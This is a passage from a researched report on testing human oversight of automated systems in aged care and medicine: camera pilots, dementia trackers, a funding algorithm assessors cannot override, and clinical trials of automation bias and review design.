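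Accuracy figures also leave out people who refuse the system, and they don't register what staff stopped doing to make time for it.

### Setting limits with the people affected

The care home should first follow an ordinary day and night of care and note every moment the system would change. A bedroom camera, for example, changes the night check, because staff may look at a screen instead of opening the door. It also affects washing and dressing, when it should be off, and visits, when it records people who never agreed to be recorded.

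Next, the home should ask residents, families and care workers separately what would count as harm, because they disagree. Aged Care Guide's *How staff and families differ on CCTV in aged care facilities* describes an Australian survey of 81 staff and 74 relatives, in which relatives were more willing than staff to have cameras in private areas. The survey did not include residents, although they are the people being filmed. Asking "What would make you want this switched off?" is probably more useful than asking whether people approve of the technology. Some people with advanced dementia cannot answer either question, but carers who know them can say how they show distress, and an observer can look for those signs.

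The home then needs a baseline count of night visits from before the system is installed. If staff open each of the 40 bedroom doors three times a night, they make 3,600 visits a month. If the camera replaces those checks and its alerts lead to 400 visits, the number falls by almost 90%. If staff keep up the checks and also respond to the alerts, it rises by 11%. How much the camera disturbs residents therefore depends on whether staff stop the routine checks, as well as on its accuracy. Being filmed is also an intrusion, and fewer visits may not make up for it, so the home should report hours of recording separately.

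Finally, the home sets its limits before the first camera goes in. They might read:

> In every four-week period, staff enter bedrooms at night at least a third less often than before. Direct contact per resident does not fall. When a resident or guardian refuses the camera, staff always switch it off within 15 minutes.

Breaking any of these limits should count as a pause condition. The limit on refusals should apply to each refusal rather than to an average, because honouring 97% of refusals does not help the person whose refusal staff ignored. It is also hard to prove from routine use that staff meet this limit. If they honour all of the first 20 refusals, the true rate could still be as low as about 86%. The home can learn more from a rehearsal in which an actor playing a resident asks a night carer to turn the camera off, and the tester checks whether the carer knows how, has permission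 and does it.

### Cameras in two South Australian care homes

In a government pilot of cameras in South Australian aged care, alerts took up too much of the staff's attention. There was a good reason to try cameras. National Seniors Australia's *Aged care CCTV trial ‘failures’ reported* says that residents' relatives had exposed abuse in aged care with cameras they planted themselves, and that people hoped the trial would also ease staff workloads.

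The state health department, SA Health, ran the pilot from March 2021 to March 2022 to test whether audio-visual monitoring was acceptable and workable. It used two of its own sites: Northgate House, a specialist residential mental health service, and the aged care service at Mount Pleasant District Hospital. Cameras and sound recorders went into bedrooms and common areas, and software looked for falls, calls for help, screams and movements that suggested someone needed assistance. According to InnovationAus' *‘Botched’ aged care AI camera trial generates 12,000 false alerts*, the software sent its alerts by text message to a monitoring centre, which passed them on to staff in the home.

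When the pilot began, Australian Seniors News reported that recording in a bedroom required the consent of the resident or a guardian, who could withdraw it at any stage. PwC, the consulting firm that evaluated the pilot, recorded consent for 41 of the 57 residents.

Over the year the system raised more than 12,000 alerts that nobody verified as true events, about 33 a day, or 16 a day per home. SA Health and the homes had expected ten false alerts a day, according to iTnews' *South Australia's aged care AI trial produced 12,000 false alarms*. Many alerts occurred when staff crouched to help a resident move, which the software classified as a fall. The software was also too sensitive to noise, and it could not distinguish people from objects until the supplier patched it.

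The software improved over the year but still raised many false alerts in its last months, and by then staff could no longer respond to every alert. At least one alert they left unanswered was for a real fall by a resident. The nurses' union ANMF (SA Branch) reports in *12,000 false alerts in failed CCTV aged care trial* that staff felt overwhelmed and called the volume "unexpected and unacceptable". If each alert had taken three minutes, a home would have lost 48 minutes of care a day.

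"Not verified as true" describes the 12,000 alerts more accurately than the headlines' "false", because staff who no longer answer every alert cannot know which unanswered ones were real. More than one fall may therefore have been missed.

Many participants still accepted the technology. Residents were mostly unconcerned by the false alerts and did not find them disruptive, and some took comfort in the extra attention. The clearest harm in this pilot was to the time and attention of staff, though an outsider would probably have expected privacy to be the main complaint. One resident may resent a visit that another would welcome as company, so a home has to ask residents how they felt about visits as well as count them. The finding is limited because more than a quarter of residents had not agreed to a bedroom camera and could not say what it was like to live with one.

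PwC concluded that the software was not yet accurate enough for residential aged care, and that the pilot could not show whether the software had made care better or safer. PwC had not assessed the capability of the technology itself, and suspected that the project had allowed too little time to adapt the software to the homes. It recommended more testing in context before anyone installs the technology across a whole site.

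A silent trial would have been an easy way to do such testing. At 33 alerts a day, one week would have produced about 230 for the team to check against the footage, and the crouching problem would have been obvious. The pilot should also have been paused when false alerts exceeded the figure of ten a day. They ran at about three times that number, yet the pilot continued for its full 12 months.

In September 2022, a written answer in the Parliament of South Australia (2022) gave the cost as A$839,564, against a budget of A$785,000, and said the system was still in place at both sites but no longer operating.

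### Sensors and trackers in dementia care

Dementia Australia's *Review into Technology and CCTV in aged care South Australia Oct 2022* (2022) draws on the pilot to argue that video surveillance may disrupt care and so lower its quality. The charity says there is too little evidence that surveillance alone reduces injuries such as falls. It also cites a study in psychiatric care where cameras made residents and staff feel more secure without making them objectively safer, so measuring only how safe people felt would have made the cameras look successful.

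Results in England are more encouraging. Cornwall Council's *Sensor based falls prevention technology pilot* evaluated falls sensors in a small number of care homes. The most positive accounts came from homes that used the sensors to support attentive care rather than replace staff. Staff there used alerts and recordings to spot patterns and change care plans, and could reassure residents promptly without a loud alarm in the room. The homes used four different technologies, so the evaluation cannot show which worked best, and homes that were already attentive might have done well with any of them. The contrast with South Australia still suggests that a home should test whether an alert leads to better care for the resident, as well as how fast somebody arrives.

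Location trackers can give a person with dementia more freedom or less. Suppose Mr Lee used to go out only twice a week, with his daughter, because staff feared he would get lost alone. He now wears a watch that shows staff where he is. If he walks to the park every day, he has more freedom. If he still goes out only twice a week, he has lost privacy and gained nothing. If an alert at the garden gate brings a carer who turns him round, he may have less freedom than before. To tell these outcomes apart, the home should count his outings, how often staff stopped him and how often he came to harm, and compare each count with the month before he had the watch. Counting rescues would not show which outcome had occurred.

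Consent also needs to be renewed more often in dementia care. A man who agreed to wear the watch in March may not remember in June that he is wearing it. Staff can ask him again each morning when they offer it to him. If he keeps taking it off, they should treat this as a possible refusal before they treat it as a symptom, and discuss it with whoever speaks for him. A tester can check the care notes to see whether staff considered a refusal first and had that discussion.

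Overriding a resident's refusal to wear a tracking watch may sometimes be justified, for example when the resident has twice walked onto a main road at night. The alternative may be a locked door, which is more restrictive than a watch. A fair test compares the watch with the precautions the care home would otherwise take, and records who decided, why, and when they will review the decision.

### Prompts for conversations about dying

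Hospitals use mortality predictions to remind doctors to ask seriously ill patients what care they want while there is still time to act on the answer. The argument for this is strong, because patients whom nobody asks may spend their last weeks in treatment they would have declined.

The best-known trial, from the University of Pennsylvania, is *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians on Serious Illness Conversations Among Patients With Cancer* (2020), in which Manz, Parikh and colleagues studied 78 cancer clinicians and 14,607 patients. Groups of clinicians started receiving a weekly email at different, randomly chosen times. The email listed upcoming patients whose predicted risk of dying within six months was at least 10%, and compared the clinician's record of conversations about patients' goals and wishes with that of colleagues.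 Clinicians also received a text message on the day of the appointment. They recorded these conversations at 15.2% of visits by high-risk patients, up from 3.6% without the prompts.

A 2023 follow-up by the same team looked at patients who later died. The share who received cancer drugs shortly before death was 7.5% with the prompts and 10.4% without them. The prompts had no clear effect on hospice enrolment, intensive care or deaths in hospital.

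These results are useful, but they don't establish that the conversations respected patients. A recorded conversation could have been an hour of careful discussion or two blunt sentences at the end of an appointment. Less treatment near death is good if patients chose it and bad if doctors stopped offering treatment that patients wanted. The trial also combined the prediction with reminders and comparisons between colleagues, so reminders without an algorithm might have achieved much of the effect.

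A hospital that introduces such prompts could ask a sample of patients, a few days later, whether they had wanted the conversation, whether the doctor had asked permission first, and whether they had been able to postpone it. For patients who stated a wish, the hospital could check whether the care they received matched it. Doctors also need to know what the threshold means. Of patients with a predicted risk of exactly 10%, nine in ten should be alive six months later if the prediction is sound. A doctor who treats the prompt as a prognosis rather than a reason to ask about wishes will frighten many people who are not about to die.

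Tests also need to cover patients whose doctors receive no prompt. If doctors come to wait for the text message, a patient with a low risk score who wants to talk about dying may find it harder to start the conversation than before. The hospital can look for this omission error by comparing conversation rates among low-risk patients before and after the prompts begin.

### An algorithm that assessors may not override

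Australia's Support at Home programme pays for help that lets older people stay in their own homes. An assessor interviews the person, for up to three hours in complex cases, and enters the answers in a digital questionnaire called the Integrated Assessment Tool. One algorithm then sets the level of funding and another sets the person's priority in the queue. *Aged Care Single Assessment System*, from the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO), describes the funding algorithm as rules-based, and the system does not use machine learning.

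Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*, an analysis from April 2026, lists eight funding levels, from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year. An error of one level raises or lowers a person's funding by between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year.

According to an internal email in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), human "assessment delegates" decide the funding level, but they must follow methods set out in the rules, and the algorithm is part of that process. Since November 1, 2025, the law has not allowed them to depart from the algorithm's result. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that a department official confirmed this to senators, one of whom asked what the delegate was for in that case. Although the delegates formally make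 the decision, they lack authority over it, which is one of the basic conditions for oversight.

The government argues that a standard method shares limited funding consistently and fairly. Assessors who can override a result may do so more often for families who argue well. More than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help at the end of June 2026, so a generous decision for one person may lengthen the wait for another.

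But consistency means only that two people with the same answers get the same result. If the questionnaire misses something important about someone, the result will be wrong for everyone in that position. Ideally, the designers would have checked whether people at each level got the services they needed and did well. The April analysis found no public evidence that they had. Instead, experts had estimated how much support a given set of answers called for.

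By April, about 800 people had asked for a review of their assessment, and requests for help to an advocacy network for older people had risen by 50% in three months. In June, SBS News' *'Never seen anything so complicated'* (2026) reported on a man who died after the system had ranked him as low priority, and on a rapid review that the government had started without publicity. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) lists flaws in the assessment tool, long waits and rising prices among the features that too often speed up older people's decline.

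The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, who investigates complaints about the federal government, published a 104-page report on October 26, 2026. He found that the department had run the system unreasonably. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that he called the system a "technological black box" and found that public information did not explain how answers turned into results. The department had also not followed two recommendations from the inquiry into Robodebt, an earlier scheme whose automated system miscalculated debts. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* quotes Anderson as writing that a reasonable person would "lack confidence that the system is in fact fair and consistent".

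SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) reports that one complaint in the report came from the family of a woman with a progressive neurological disease who faced a wait of ten to eleven months. The Ombudsman also criticised the department for making too little use of complaints to detect faults. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair* adds that the department had not verified whether all assessors had the required clinical qualifications, so the answers entered into the algorithm could be wrong.

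The department cited 22,000 live trials of the questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 that had informed changes to the funding algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

The Ombudsman's investigation shows that people could not find out how the algorithm had reached a decision about their lives, and that the person who had met them could not correct that decision. Both are failures of dignity, however accurate the algorithm is. The investigation did not measure the algorithm's clinical validity or how often its results were wrong, so it cannot support a claim that the algorithm is usually wrong.

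The Ombudsman made ten recommendations, including changing the law to let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department "noted" that recommendation and pointed to a narrower process for escalating complex cases. Ministers acknowledged that the assessment system "isn't always getting it right". The department had published information about the funding algorithm on October 6, but the Ombudsman was unsure whether outside experts could reproduce results from it. The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027, and an independent review of both algorithms is due in the first half of that year.

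In November, a Senate committee went further in an interim report that made 19 recommendations and called for an immediate change in the law to let clinicians override the algorithms, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*, a summary of an ABC story. The committee extended its inquiry to November 2027, and the governing party's senators reserved their comments for the final report.

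### Measuring whether people can contest a decision

If assessments continued at roughly the 2024–25 pace, the 800 requests for review came from about 1% of the people assessed. That could mean nearly everyone got a fair result, or that few people had the strength and information to object, so neither side can settle this dispute by counting challenges.

The number of successful challenges means little unless independent experts also reassess a random sample of all results. Suppose 100 people out of 10,000 challenge their result and 60 succeed. If the experts find that 1% of results were wrong, there were about 100 wrong results and the challenges corrected about 60% of them. If they find that 10% were wrong, the challenges corrected only about 6%. The sample should also show whether people who live alone or speak little English are less likely to challenge a wrong result.

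The same reassessment could test the override before Parliament votes on it. Assessors would record the level they thought right before seeing the algorithm's, and the official result would stand for the time being. Experts who didn't know which level was the assessor's and which was the algorithm's would then judge a sample of the cases. If the algorithm is wrong in 10% of cases and assessors would wrongly change 3% of its correct results, they would have to correct more than 27% of its errors to reduce errors overall. Assessors might easily manage this, but nobody has shown that they would.

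The study would disadvantage people whose official level the experts found too low, so the government would have to correct those results promptly. Even if overrides did not reduce errors, people would still need an explanation they can understand and a person with the power to correct mistakes.

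## What to change when oversight fails the test

Suppose the pharmacists catch 70% of the discharge model's wrong drafts, but the hospital needs them to catch 90%. The hospital can change the screen, the order of work, the training, the workload or the range of cases the model handles. It can also add a second check, let the model act without case-by-case review, or decide not to use it. The best choice depends on why the pharmacists missed the errors.

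| What the test found | What to try first |
|---|---|
| Reviewers who are right alone are wrong with the output | Change the screen, or have them decide before they see the output |
| Reviewers miss typical errors even with unlimited time | Train them on the system's real errors |
| Reviewers catch errors at a quiet desk but not on a busy shift | Add staff time, or send fewer cases through the system |
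| Most missed errors come from one kind of case | Stop using the system for that kind of case |
| Reviewers are wrong with or without the system | Improve the records they work from, or add a different kind of check |
| Reviewers spot errors, but the corrections don't reach everyone | Fix the software or the handover |
| Reviewers spoil more right outputs than they correct wrong ones | Limit what they may change, or stop reviewing every case |
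| Care still has more errors than without the system after every affordable change | Do not deploy |

### A trial of warning signals

The Lahore team that found that doctors trained in AI scored 14 points lower with flawed advice has since tested a change to the screen. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors, all trained in using language models, six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which the doctors could consult or ignore. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

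One randomly chosen group of doctors also received a "nudge", a design feature that steers people without restricting their choices. When they opened a recommendation, they saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests at the top of the panel. Below it, the recommendation carried a numerical rating and a traffic light, both based on the average confidence of three language models from different families. According to a copy of the trial's registration on Syfrah (2026), the light was red if that average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was at or above that level but below 100%, and green if it was 100%.

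Graders marked the same parts of the answers as in the earlier trial, again without knowing which group a doctor was in. Doctors with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on average (95% interval, 1.4 to 13.9). The nudge probably helped, but the benefit could be too small to matter or large enough to offset most of the harm in the earlier trial. The doctors received the accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so the trial cannot show which of them worked.

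The traffic light may also work less well on real errors than on planted ones. Three other models have a good chance of disagreeing with an error a researcher has inserted, but on difficult cases they may make the same mistakes as ChatGPT. Models that monitor brain-scan software sometimes share that software's mistakes in the same way.

### Why both rates need retesting

The 7.6-point gain is an average over all six cases, so scores could have fallen on some of them. The nudge might have raised scores by 15 points on the three cases with flawed advice and left the others unchanged. Or it might have raised them by 20 points on the flawed cases and lowered them by five on the rest, because doctors had started to distrust good advice. Both patterns give an average close to 7.6, but they would have very different effects on a ward where nearly all the advice is right.

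Suppose a warning on the screen raises the pharmacists' catch rate from 70% to 85%, but also raises their wrongful override rate from 1% to 2.5%:

| | Errors per 1,000 in a test where half the drafts are wrong | Errors per 1,000 on a ward where 5% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 155 | about 25 |
| After the warning | about 88 | about 31 |

The warning appears to succeed in the test but makes care worse on the ward. At a 5% error rate, the catch rate has to rise by more than 19 percentage points for each extra point of wrongful overrides for care to improve. The hospital therefore has to remeasure both rates after any change and calculate the net effect at the real error rate.

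General warnings seem especially likely to cause wrongful overrides. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (2026) reports three experiments with an invented disease that support the idea that such warnings make people less likely to adopt an AI's bias. But a notice that "AI can make mistakes" doesn't help a pharmacist tell a wrong draft from a right one. A signal that appears mainly on wrong drafts can raise the catch rate with fewer wrongful overrides.

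### Deciding before seeing the output

If reviewers are right on their own but wrong with the output, the hospital can have them commit to an answer before they see it. The dermatologists who worked this way lost only seven points to wrong advice, but they rejected most of the right advice they needed. Other clinicians have been more willing to change their minds. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), five junior specialists corrected between 35% and 47% of their wrong first diagnoses with the AI's help.

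Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, directly compared showing doctors the AI's analysis before and after they gave their own answers. Seventy American doctors diagnosed up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to compare its reasoning with the doctor's. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% before they saw it and 82% afterwards. The final three-point gap could be due to chance, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher.

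This trial mostly measured how well doctors used good advice, because the AI alone scored 87% and nobody had planted errors. Using data from 52 clinical studies, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* that clinicians benefited more when they viewed the case and the output together. Deciding first therefore seems to give reviewers some protection from wrong advice but lose them some of the benefit of right advice. It makes most sense where errors are dangerous and the system is no better than the reviewer.

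Clinicians can also sway the AI. Everett and colleagues checked 58 cases, half in which doctors entered their own answers first and half in which the AI went first. All three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list in 48% of the doctor-first cases and 3% of the AI-first cases. A second opinion adds little if it repeats the first, so the system should produce its answer before it receives the clinician's.

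For drafted text, deciding first may take too much time. A pharmacist who writes the whole medicines list before opening the draft saves no time by using it. As a compromise, the pharmacist could note the most dangerous medicines on the chart, such as blood thinners and insulin, before the draft appears. This should help most with catching omissions, and the hospital can test it by planting a few dozen errors in drafts.

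Deciding before seeing the AI doesn't seem to help people notice that a system is getting worse. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, 48 participants worked with a diagnostic system that became less reliable as they used it. Only three people in each group of 24 mentioned the decline unprompted. When asked directly, 33% of those who decided first and 42% of those who saw the AI first reported it.

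Once reviewers decide before seeing the AI's advice, the software can prompt them when they disagree with it. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested such prompts with 96 physicians, who diagnosed ten cases and then saw advice from GPT-5.2. Physicians reminded of their responsibility whenever they disagreed with the AI were right 71.7% of the time, compared with 59.2% in the control group. Physicians who had only read that they bore full responsibility scored about the same as the control group (59.6%). Those who had read that responsibility was shared equally scored 49.6%, though that drop could be due to chance.

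A memo stressing accountability is therefore a poor remedy for missed errors. The prompts look more promising, but the cases came from a licensing examination, and GPT-5.2 was probably right on nearly all of them. Physicians who received the prompts changed their answers more often, which raises accuracy when the AI is right and lowers it when the AI is wrong. The prompts also cannot help when the physician and the AI make the same mistake.

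### When explanations help and when they mislead

A 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues gave reason to doubt that explaining an AI system's answers helps reviewers spot bad reasoning. The Hospitalist reports that 226 hospital clinicians saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without, as they diagnosed nine written cases of acute respiratory failure. Accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points with a standard model and its explanations, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023). It fell by 11.3 points with a deliberately biased model, and explanations did not reverse the drop.

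University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how the explanations highlighted the model's use of irrelevant features, such as low bone density. Clinicians saw this evidence of the fault and still followed the model.

Language models can explain a diagnosis in words, which might be easier to check than a highlighted image. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested 101 American radiologists on 20 cases each. A control group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The ranges below depend on whether the explanation was also correct.

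| What radiologists saw | How often the AI's first diagnosis was right | Followed it when right | Followed it when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists who saw the AI's step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those working without AI. Neither of the other two formats for presenting the AI's answer clearly improved accuracy. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists recognise errors.

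But the table shows that radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with almost no explanation. The reasoning helped partly because GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned in steps, and partly because radiologists followed its correct advice more often. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage, although another analysis that adjusted for correctness did find one. Radiologists also followed a correct diagnosis slightly more often when the reasoning behind it was wrong (94%) than when it was right (91%), so they are unlikely to have been checking the reasoning closely.

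The danger of the ranked list is clearer. A list of five looks complete, and Spitzer and colleagues suggest that it discourages readers from considering anything else. If reviewers miss errors at a hospital whose software shows such a list, the hospital should try hiding the list.

Explaining an AI's answers about images has added little in other work. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. AI raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Highlighting the areas behind its answer raised accuracy only to 88.5%, and that further gain could be due to chance. For a discharge draft, a link from each medicine to its entry in the drug chart is probably more useful than the model's account of its reasoning, because the pharmacist can check the entry independently. But these links would not reveal a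 medicine missing from the draft.

### Training, workload and the choice of cases

Training is the usual response to a failed test because it is cheap and nothing else has to change. The first Lahore trial showed that wrong advice could still mislead doctors after 20 hours of training. Training makes most sense when reviewers have plenty of time but still miss typical errors, and it should then use errors from the hospital's own system. Reviewers may also differ in the help they need. In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026), AI raised the average accuracy of 227 radiologists by only 0.52 percentage points. Among radiologists whose confidence matched their accuracy equally well, those who were more accurate without AI tended to gain less from it.

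If the pharmacists fail only on busy shifts, the hospital has to give them more time or fewer drafts. It can also use the model more selectively. Suppose 400 of every 1,000 drafts involve a medicine that doctors changed in the last day, and these contain 40 of the model's 50 errors. The hospital could have pharmacists write those 400 lists by hand and use the model for the other 600.

If pharmacists still catch 70% of the model's errors and wrongly override 1% of its correct drafts, reviewing all 1,000 drafts leaves about 25 errors. With the split, they make six errors in the 400 lists they write themselves, at their usual rate of 15 per 1,000. In the other 600, they miss three of the model's ten errors and add about six. The total falls to about 15, the same as if pharmacists wrote every list, without anyone getting better at catching errors. A shift with 40 patients takes 176 minutes instead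 of 160. The lists pharmacists write are those with recent changes, which are probably harder for them too. If they get twice as many of these wrong, the total is about 21.

### Adding a second check

A second reviewer helps less than one might expect, because that person also introduces errors into some correct lists. The first pharmacist leaves 25 errors per 1,000 lists. If a second pharmacist catches 70% of those but wrongly changes 1% of the correct lists, about 17 errors remain, so the hospital has doubled its checking time to remove about eight.

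Even this assumes that the second pharmacist is as good at finding the errors the first one missed as at finding any others. Those errors are likely to be the hardest to find, and a colleague's signature may make the second pharmacist less careful. If the second pharmacist catches only 30% of them, about 27 errors remain, more than before. At a catch rate of about 40%, the number remaining would be the same as before.

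A second check works better if it fails on different cases from the first. ScienceBlog's *Human-AI Teams Make Better Medical Diagnoses* reports on a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses, in which physicians and five language models diagnosed over 2,100 cases. Combinations of the two were more accurate than either alone, because people and models tended to make different errors. For the discharge lists, a simple program that compares each draft with the drug chart might catch more errors than a check by another tired pharmacist. The program should flag discrepancies for the pharmacist to resolve, because automatic changes could introduce new errors.

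### The case for less human review

Sometimes the review itself causes the failure. The strongest case for removing it comes from the August 2026 *JAMA* essay *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, by Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues. They argue that AI already equals or outperforms doctors at taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, recommending standard treatment and managing chronic disease.

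Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) presents evidence that human correction worsens results once AI alone is consistently better. A 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine, found that combining people with AI improved results when people were better than the AI and worsened them when the AI was better. The essay attributes this partly to people's tendency to distrust algorithms even after learning that they are more accurate, which seems strongest among experts. It also cites a trial in which a voice-based AI adjusted insulin doses for patients with type 2 diabetes. Those patients reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for patients whose doctors adjusted the doses.

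Several newer comparisons include all three arrangements. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) collects results from two, by McDuff and colleagues on difficult diagnoses and by Goh and colleagues on treatment decisions. *EpiScreen* (2026) used 300 patient records to test software that looks for signs of epilepsy.

| Study and measure | Clinician alone | Clinician with AI | AI alone |
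|---|---|---|---|
| McDuff and colleagues (2025), right diagnosis among top ten | 44% | 52% | 59% |
| Goh and colleagues (2025), treatment score | 36% | 43% | 44% |
| Everett and colleagues (2026), diagnostic score | 75% | 82–85% | 87% |
| *EpiScreen* (2026), accuracy of trainees | 79% | 88% | 81% |
| *EpiScreen* (2026), accuracy of senior doctors | 82% | 89% | 81% |

The results fit the pattern in the essay. In the first three studies, the AI did much better than clinicians, who added nothing to its performance, though in Everett and colleagues' trial the gap between the AI alone and the combination could be due to chance. In the epilepsy study, the AI and the clinicians did about equally well, and together they did clearly better than either alone. The first three studies used GPT-4 or a version of Google's PaLM 2. Current models are much stronger, so the clinician's contribution to accuracy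 on tasks like these has probably shrunk further.

In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, W. Nicholson Price II (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from the practical limits on clinicians. Price argues that regulators and hospitals leave much of the work of governing AI to individual providers, who are poorly prepared for it. Clinicians lack the time and often the training, and they learn to defer to a system that is usually right.

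Often there is also no suitable clinician available, a problem that better training cannot solve. In an interview with Michigan Law, Price gives the example of a tool that does part of an ophthalmologist's job. It could help people who have no ophthalmologist nearby, but not if an ophthalmologist has to check every answer.

Price would keep some clinicians in oversight roles for now, but he wants hospitals to define what they are there to do, because explaining a result kindly and checking its accuracy are different jobs. In the longer term, according to The Regulatory Review, he wants developers to show that their systems work with minimal oversight, and experts to audit random samples afterwards. This would move error detection from the person treating the patient to people with the time and data to do it.

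### Where the two sides part

The American Medical Association disagrees with the *JAMA* essay. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios that "physicians have to be in the loop" because healthcare is about people (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). Two of the essay's four authors have financial interests in medical AI, according to Medical Economics. Neal Khosla runs the health company Curai, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI. These interests are a reason to check the essay's evidence, but much of it comes from independent researchers and supports the same conclusion.

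A better objection is that most of the evidence comes from written or simulated cases. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) adds that many participants in such studies had never used advanced generative AI, so experienced users might contribute more. Most of these studies also let doctors use the advice as they wished. A reviewer who could intervene only for a short list of dangerous errors would have fewer chances to change right answers to wrong ones.

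The break-even condition helps show where the disagreement lies. Suppose a system is wrong in 2% of test cases, while reviewers catch 40% of its errors and wrongly override 1% of its correct outputs. The system alone makes 20 errors per 1,000 cases, and review raises this to about 22. On these figures, the essay is right and the hospital should no longer review every case.

Now suppose the system is wrong in 4% of real cases, because real patients are more varied than those in the test. It would make 40 errors per 1,000 cases alone and about 34 with review, so the same reviewers would now reduce errors. Review can also become worthwhile when errors are weighted by harm. If an error by the system is three times as harmful as one by the reviewer, review reduces harm even at the original 2% error rate. People who accept the same test results can therefore disagree about whether review helps,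 because they expect different errors in real use.

Those unseen errors can be severe. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* cites a study of 31 language models answering real requests for specialist advice, in which the recommendations could have caused severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases. A newer model's rate may be far lower, but a hospital needs to measure it for the system it intends to leave unsupervised.

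Reviewers are harder to assess in live care. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists who used AI to look for blood clots in the lungs on more than 100,000 scans. When a radiologist diagnosed a clot that the AI had not flagged, 54% of follow-up scans within 30 days showed no clot, according to both the radiologist and the AI. Some of those overrides were presumably wrong, but in other cases treatment may have dissolved the clot, so 54% is not the share of overrides that were wrong.

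Errors that the test set doesn't cover are a stronger reason to monitor the system's overall behavior than to have doctors check each case. Any doctor would have noticed within a morning that the kidney model was flagging every infant after a change of file format, but an automatic count of its outputs would also have shown the problem. A hospital that stops reviewing each case needs such counts, random audits and pause conditions, and staff with the time to act on them.

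An unsupervised system also needs someone to answer for its results. Liu and Wu's experiment suggests that making physicians responsible does not by itself make them more accurate, but a patient harmed by such a system still needs an explanation and a way to seek redress. The hospital has to decide in advance who will provide both. Clinicians may also add the most when the task is communication. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, health professionals rated explanations of end-of-life care for medical validity. An estimated 85% of ratings were favourable for AI drafts that physicians had revised, compared with 65% for physicians' own text and 53% for unrevised AI drafts.

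The discharge model clearly should not act unsupervised, because it makes 50 errors per 1,000 alone, while pharmacists writing by hand make 15. The choice is harder for the simulated AI that read knee scans, because it was right 80% of the time alone and 77% after radiologists reviewed its readings. A hospital with such a system could reasonably test having radiologists review only some of the scans.

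### Retesting the new arrangement

A hospital that changes the screen and then repeats the test may see an improvement that isn't real. If the pharmacists' true catch rate is 75%, they could easily score 70% in the first test and 80% in the second by chance. It is safer to assign pharmacists at random to the old or new screen and test both groups at the same time. The cases should be new, because pharmacists will remember the errors they missed.

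The hospital should also decide beforehand how many remedies it will try. If it keeps trying remedies until a test comes out well, the model will eventually pass by chance and be used on the wards. If the agreed attempts fail and pharmacists still make fewer errors working by hand, the hospital should leave the model switched off, even if it has already paid for the licence.

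## Checking reliance and skill after the system goes live

Passing the retest shows that the pharmacists checked drafts well during the test, but their habits will change as they use the discharge model after it goes live. After months of good drafts, they may stop opening the drug chart. On wards with too many alerts, staff may start dismissing correct alerts along with false ones. Experience can also help. Pharmacists may learn that the model tends to omit medicines restarted that morning, and look for those first. People who spend a year checking lists instead of writing them may get worse at writing one when the model is off.

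Some of these changes raise accuracy and others lower it, so a hospital that compares accuracy at launch with accuracy a year later may see little difference, even if its staff work quite differently.

### Four effects of repeated use

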